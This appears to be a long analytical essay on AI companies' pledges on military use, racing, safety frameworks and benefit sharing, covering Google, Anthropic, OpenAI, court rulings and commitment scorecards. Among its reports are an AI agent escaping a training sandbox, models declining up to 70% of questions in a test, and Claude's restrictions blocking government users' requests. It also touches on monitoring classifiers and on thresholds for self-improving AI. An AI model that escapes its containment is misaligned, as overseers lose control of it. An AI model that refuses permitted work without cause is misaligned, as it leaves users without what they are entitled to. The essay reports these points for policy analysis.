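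The word "lawful" does not restrict surveillance much either. American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and feed it to an AI system. Legal experts told Nolan that this would amount in practice to mass surveillance of Americans.

Google could have argued that the agreement was compatible with its 2018 pledge on weapons. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so its principal purpose is not to injure people, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such models are still too large and slow to run on a drone. The agreement would have been harder to reconcile with the surveillance pledge. Because Google had deleted both pledges, it did not have to defend the agreement against them, and employees who opposed the deal could no longer cite a company promise.

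### Why employees had less influence in 2026

More than 560 Google employees had signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse this kind of deal. The Information reported the agreement a day later. The letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, and several employees publicly criticised the company. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, called the agreement's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

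Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. This drop exaggerates the loss of interest, because many employees did not know about the deal. According to the DeepMind researcher, management never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that technology workers have less bargaining power after years of layoffs, and that managers hope AI may replace some of them. She also said that Google shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists after the Maven protest, which made it harder for employees to organise.

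Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could give up Maven and still compete for other government work. By April 2026 its managers had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so employees could no longer argue that signing would make Google stand out.

### Anthropic's two limits

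Anthropic did not exist in 2018, but its terms for the Pentagon covered subjects from Google's old list. They prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute that followed.

Anthropic's limits covered much less than Google's list had. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet do it reliably, which leaves open that a better model might be reliable enough. The limits were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach, and it had no technical means to stop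 one.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

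Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

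Critics of ethics washing would not expect a company to keep a promise that did it this much harm. But this is only one case, and Anthropic may have expected its position to help it with other customers and with recruitment. It also could not have known the full consequences in advance, though Hegseth had told it roughly what he would do.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the designations go to different courts. Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other.

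The first law, from 2010, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled on 27 August 2026 that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The Pentagon had suggested that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

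Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case against Anthropic, emailed new contract language to its chief executive and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email was some of the best evidence, because Michael is unlikely to have sent it if he believed the company was a saboteur. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose these penalties.

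The second law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The majority read the law as requiring no bad motive, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

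On this reading, Anthropic's lack of a remote switch mattered little, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the military would need new versions. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

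The two courts mostly applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But they disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the Pentagon wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had excluded a supplier for refusing an essential contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" in the 2018 law means something deceptive, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She added that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat. If the ruling stands, any supplier that insists on limiting how the military uses its model risks that treatment as well as the loss of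 its contract. However, neither court gave companies the right to keep selling to the Pentagon on their own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026)).

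The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of its classified work had moved from Claude to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven had moved months earlier. Palantir had taken over Maven after Google left, and the programme had grown to $13 billion. Google's withdrawal in 2018 and Anthropic's refusal in 2026 each changed who supplied Maven, but neither stopped the programme.

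### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government moved against Anthropic. It announced the deal with three red lines, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. OpenAI had already removed a general ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy in January 2024.

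However, the contract also allows any lawful use. In the published part, the limit on directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limit. Even so, the limit would be only as strict as the government's own rules were in February 2026.

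OpenAI relies more on controlling how the military gets access to its models. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it wrote that the models would run only in the cloud, that OpenAI staff would be involved, and that it would run programs called classifiers to flag prohibited uses. It also said it would not put models on devices such as drones, where someone could use them in autonomous weapons. These controls address a weakness in Anthropic's approach, since they might let OpenAI detect a violation. But if the use was lawful, the contract might give OpenAI little ground to object.

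Protests achieved more at OpenAI than at Google. Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated part of it. According to The Intercept (2026), he said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services. Bullock thought OpenAI's published terms, unlike Google's, seemed to offer some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, but cautioned that unpublished parts of the contract might undermine it.

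One of those parts is in dispute. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Biddle obtained a contract document that contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. Biddle had requested only final documents, and none was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation after Biddle contacted OpenAI. The public record does not show whether the clause survived. If it did, it would weaken the safeguards on which OpenAI's case depends.

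### The case for changing course

The companies have serious arguments for working with the military on its terms. OpenAI wrote that AI will bring new dangers and that the people defending the United States should have the best tools. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made this argument more persuasive than it had been during the Maven protest. Refusing also seems to achieve little when a competitor can take over the work within months.

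Another argument is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a technology company. The appeals court wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. Military planners also need to know that a system will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Justice Department lawyers said that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)).

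These are good reasons for a company to sell AI to the military, and for the Pentagon to refuse a supplier that wants to approve individual operations. They are less convincing as reasons to have no binding limits at all, because a limit agreed in advance need not interrupt an operation. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, agreeing to Anthropic's two limits would have changed little in practice. The Pentagon objected mainly to letting a supplier set them.

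Google gave up a chance at $10 billion in 2018 and signed a contract worth at most $200 million in 2025, so money alone doesn't explain why it dropped its pledge either. Competition with other AI companies and a government that punished refusal probably mattered at least as much. But Google deleted its list a year before the government punished anyone, so it cannot claim that it was forced to.

### Autonomous weapons in government policy

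Demis Hassabis signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, including the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Eight years later, he and James Manyika cited global competition when Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. A signatory could support both the principle and Google's decision, since the principle is that all sides should show restraint, and it doesn't specify what to do when others don't.

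The Pentagon adopted more detailed principles in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A board chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had drafted the principles.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them, although the deputy secretary can waive most of the review requirements in an emergency. The 2023 revision also requires AI in these weapons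 to follow the 2020 principles, which made the principles part of a procedure that someone can check.

The department's leadership now supports the principles less. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum has a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which he presented as a clarification, not a repeal. The directive was still in force in February, when OpenAI's contract cited it. Congress has told the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days but has not made the directive's requirements law, so a later secretary could weaken them without a vote in Congress.

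States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They have found it much harder to turn these into a treaty, partly because the convention works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In late 2025 a large majority in the General Assembly voted for a resolution on the subject, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

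An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than most other agreements, because few other countries could sustain an arms race in these weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI, including human control over it, in Shenzhen in November 2026.

Any agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions would have to define involvement. A person who approves each target is involved, and so is one who launches a swarm and lets it choose its own targets. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Autonomous drones are different because both militaries are already developing them.

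## Did developers keep their pledges to avoid a race and share the benefits?

Companies that build advanced AI have much the same problem as the two militaries, because a company that slows down for safety risks losing its lead. In 2017 and 2018, when OpenAI had no product to sell, it and the Asilomar participants promised to avoid this kind of race. They also promised that everyone would share in the gains.

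| Commitment | What became of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and help it (OpenAI Charter) | Weakened: OpenAI's 2026 principles omit it |
| Minimise conflicts of interest (OpenAI Charter) | Still in the text, but OpenAI's leaders own large stakes in companies it deals with |
| Cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (Asilomar 5) | Partly operationalized through shared testing, with no agreed minimum standard |
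| Strictly control self-improving systems (Asilomar 22) | Partly operationalized through a threshold and outside assessment |
| Share benefits and prosperity widely (Asilomar 14 and 15) | Operationalized at OpenAI, then weakened |
| Develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all (Asilomar 23) | Never acted on |

### The promise to step aside

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as the trigger.

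Nobody could have told when the clause applied. OpenAI's definition of AGI referred to "economically valuable work" but did not specify whether to count jobs, tasks or wages. Someone would have to estimate a rival's chance of success, which required knowing about models the rival kept secret, and judge whether the rival's values were close enough to OpenAI's. The clause also applied only if the rival got close "before we do", so OpenAI would never have to act as long as it believed it was ahead. The Charter named nobody to make these judgments, so OpenAI would make them itself, although it had the most to lose from applying the clause.

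Anthropic is the obvious test case. Former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as its stated purpose, and by 2026 it was one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. OpenAI kept competing with it, including for military work. Someone who thought Anthropic was close to AGI could call this a breach of the Charter. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic was not ahead, or that its values differed, and the Charter provides no way to settle the argument. Another passage in the Charter gave OpenAI a reason to keep racing, because it said the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence.

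OpenAI was more precise about AGI when a commercial contract depended on it. Its agreement with Microsoft long provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement that OpenAI had done so. The stop-and-assist clause never had such a panel. The software developer Simon Willison traced the Microsoft provision through OpenAI's public statements and thought it appeared to end on 27 April 2026 (Willison 2026).

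### What replaced it

A day earlier, OpenAI had published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not promise to stop competing with anyone. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

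The 2026 text goes further than the Charter in one respect, because it could cover a pause in OpenAI's own work even when OpenAI is ahead. But it is a forecast, and it specifies no trigger. The Charter's 2018 clause at least suggested a probability and a period of time, and it would have required OpenAI to give up the race. Under the 2026 text, OpenAI can carry on as soon as it judges that it has "sufficiently solved" the problems.

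Altman wrote that OpenAI had to be ready to update its positions as it learned more, and promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". His post doesn't mention the stop-and-assist clause or explain why it is missing. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that the principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively modest revenue.

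On 24 June 2026, the Charter on OpenAI's website still said it would guide the company throughout AGI's development. But three weeks earlier, OpenAI had written in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work. Neither the Charter nor the new principles specify which text prevails if they conflict. OpenAI appears to have replaced the clause with weaker wording and left the old wording online. No outside body can enforce either version.

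### A new mission statement and a new structure

OpenAI began as a charity, so each year it has to describe its mission to the US tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether it still deserves tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the tax returns from 2016 to 2024. In 2018, OpenAI dropped a sentence about sharing its plans openly, and in 2022 it added the word "safely". In its 2024 return, it cut the statement to one sentence saying that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

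Most of the criticism has been about the removal of the word "safely". Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told readers the boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety without it. However, the new sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, which dealt with safety separately. The same edit removed a promise that OpenAI would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which reflects a bigger change in the company. OpenAI said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

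By then OpenAI did need to generate a return. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured to let investors own shares with no cap on their profits. The company had a reasonable argument for seeking the money. It had written in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", and Altman argued in 2026 that building more infrastructure would make AI cheaper for everyone.

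In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26%, Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation still controls the company because it appoints the board. Gioino wrote that the nonprofit had ceded 74% control, but 74% is the share of the company that others own.

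The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have challenged the plan in court. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state obtained concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This is stricter than anything in the Charter because a state official can enforce it.

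But most of the people who must apply this rule are also responsible for the company's profits. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The agreement required OpenAI to add, within a year, a director who did not sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline.

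The review is also relevant to the Charter's promise to "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest". It reported that Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman and two other OpenAI leaders also held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. The reviewers are campaigners who had already complained to the attorney general, and owning a stake does not prove that it affected a decision. Still, it is hard to see how this arrangement minimizes conflicts.

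### Do rivals cooperate on safety?

Under the fifth Asilomar principle, AI teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Developers have cooperated to some extent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

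OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company let a competitor publish unflattering results about its products, but the models were already on sale, so neither gave its rival a say over their release.

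In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards on site. One was METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI and had just finished a similar assessment at Anthropic. Sharing an examiner could make the two companies easier to compare, but it is not the same as agreeing on a standard.

There is also good evidence of racing. OpenAI wrote in its revised safety framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). It attached conditions, including that it would publicly admit the change and remain more protective than the rival. Even so, the least careful developer can influence how careful OpenAI is, which is close to what the Asilomar principle was meant to prevent.

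The companies' finances also make slowing down expensive. Anthropic had $895.4 billion in computing commitments and $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research. Both positions make sense for a company that thinks the race is dangerous and that dropping out would not stop it, but they make the principle of avoiding a race depend on somebody else acting first.

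OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the isolated environment in which the company was training it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", though the company gave no figure. This is the clearest example of a developer giving up time for safety, but it followed an accident in OpenAI's own laboratory, whereas Asilomar's participants wanted rivals to agree on precautions beforehand.

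On 30 November OpenAI proposed such an agreement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

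A shared number would improve on the 2017 wording, because companies could at least disagree about the same thing. But perplexity depends on the test text and how a model divides it into pieces, and it doesn't measure what an agent can do with tools. More importantly, OpenAI didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The twenty-second Asilomar principle covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve", meaning that they help build better versions of themselves, which then do the same. It requires "strict safety and control measures" if this could rapidly increase their capabilities. In 2017 this was a distant possibility. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved in the process.

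Anthropic's safety policy quantifies the concern with a threshold, which is reached when AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. This is much more specific than the principle, but Anthropic still had to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and outsiders repeatedly questioned its estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

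Anthropic's public report that August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as saying that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

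METR also made its own estimate, for which its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. An index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

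These figures do not show whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two. The interval includes values above and below two, and the threshold concerns only acceleration caused by AI, whereas 1.9 covers all causes. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which would put AI's own effect at about 1.7. Most of the tests also had clear right answers, while research is often messier. However, Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

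Anthropic then changed its position within about a week. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment, filed on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

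To its credit, Anthropic declared the threshold met before the evidence was conclusive. But the declaration did not stop the company from offering Mythos 5.2, and by early December it had announced no pause in its research. The main visible control was METR's assessment, which began in August, so it was not a response to the declaration. METR could report its findings but could not order Anthropic to do anything.

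Competition limited even what was disclosed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason for secrecy, since publishing ways to speed up AI development would make the race worse. But the public then has to rely on METR's judgement about whether the controls are strict enough.

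### Who has to share the gains?

Principles 14 and 15 call for AI to benefit as many people as possible and for its economic gains to be "shared broadly", but neither sets an amount. Hibbard objected in 2017 that developers could satisfy both with subsistence payments to people who lost their jobs, while a few others became enormously rich.

OpenAI's profit cap was the most concrete mechanism that any large developer adopted. When OpenAI began taking investment in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. In 2023 it said the cap was meant to share the benefits and to avoid the temptation to "capture value without bound" by releasing something dangerous. It added that the nonprofit could cancel OpenAI's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

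The restructuring replaced this cap with the Foundation's 26% stake, which is better for the charity in some circumstances and much worse in others. As a simplified example, suppose that investors put in $1 billion and that the cap entitled them to the first $100 billion of profits.

| Total profits paid out | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | Nothing | $20.8 billion |
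| $135 billion | $35 billion | About $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The cap gave the charity most of the money only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which would probably happen if it built AGI first. The Foundation can receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference. But OpenAI weakened its commitment in the situation the Charter was written for.

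The Foundation must use its assets for charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can sue if it does not. This requirement is the closest thing to a binding duty to share the gains from AI. It comes from charity law and the decision to found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, before the Charter and the Asilomar principles. The Foundation can choose whom to help, so the requirement does not entitle people who lose their jobs to AI to a share.

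Anthropic has weaker arrangements. It is also a public benefit corporation, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding, and not the intended beneficiaries, can sue to enforce its duty to balance public and private interests. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed to give people without a financial stake a say over the board, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust, and choosing directors is in any case different from distributing profits.

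OpenAI's newer principles place more of the responsibility for sharing the benefits on others. Altman wants "everyone" to have an excellent life, and suggests that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can take part. OpenAI itself offers cheap access to AI. Access is valuable, but providing it also gains the company customers, and using ChatGPT does not give people a share of the wealth it creates.

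Principle 23, the most ambitious of the three, says that superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". No developer has given an outside body the power to decide whether its work meets this condition. In its November proposal, OpenAI left it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but did not say how society would decide or how it would stop a company that went ahead without a decision.

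The Future of Life Institute now asks for something stricter than its own principle. Its 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. More than 100,000 people have signed it, compared with 5,720 for the Asilomar principles.

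## Do more specific promises fare better?

The Asilomar participants wanted strict control of self-improving AI but did not describe the controls. Later promises were usually more concrete. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House, among other things, to have outside experts test their new models for dangerous capabilities and to reward people who reported flaws. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. If the early principles failed mainly because they were vague, we would expect companies to have kept these promises better.

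### Scoring 16 companies

The White House set out eight commitments in three pages and assigned no one to check whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the text. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator those publications showed it had met.

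The seventh commitment was among the hardest to score. Companies committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks. The researchers turned each of the first four into an indicator and had to decide what would satisfy it. To get the point for trust and safety, a company had to publicly identify its team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did, while 12 companies got the point for safety research. "Protecting children" was still vague as a separate indicator. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

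Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so the wording still left a lot to judgment.

The average company scored 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score | One of its indicators |
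|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Offer a tool to check whether the company's system made something |
| Public reporting | 64% | Report the model's limitations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Protect children |
| Sharing information | 53% | Share information on risks with government |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% | Use outside testers |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Help citizens understand the technology |
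| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Include AI systems in an existing reward scheme |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | Run a programme to detect insider threats |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The commitment to secure them has the lowest average score in the paper, whichever of the paper's two averages is used. The averages differ because the summary counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the results give Palantir full marks.

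These scores give little support to the idea that precise promises do better. A reward scheme is easy to define, and a company that wants outsiders to use one has good reason to publicise it, yet half the companies scored zero on this commitment. The vaguer commitment on risks to society did better, partly because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Companies did best at marking AI-generated content, but many passed automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did still averaged 84%, and many of them followed an existing industry standard, which may have helped more than the wording of the promise.

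A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might run an excellent programme to catch employees who steal weights and say nothing about it, because details would help a thief. It might also have given the government information that it had no right to publish. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some promises also made little sense for particular signatories, such as securing weights at a company that mostly did not develop models.

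The scores also cannot show that the promises caused the conduct, because the researchers had no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that had promised nothing. Every signatory described its model's capabilities, but companies also do this to advertise. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the first seven were already working in ways that better fitted the commitments. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, but they also included the largest developers, which can most easily afford the work.

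### Who published a safety framework

Companies made stricter promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, and the number later grew to 20. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain what it would do if a model reached them, and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also promised to publish all this in a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds to them. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

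The Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. The promise to publish therefore required almost nothing new from those three companies. The other 17 signatories are a better test of it. By late 2025, nine of them had published a framework and eight had not, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six months.

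A little under half of the companies that still had to act missed a simple, dated promise by at least nine months. The nine that published are better evidence that a promise had an effect than the White House scores are, because their frameworks came after the promise. But those companies may also have expected a law or wanted to match their competitors.

The frameworks were much less precise than the promise to publish them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 existing frameworks on 65 criteria that drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. They thought this might be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

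### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the more specific frameworks. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

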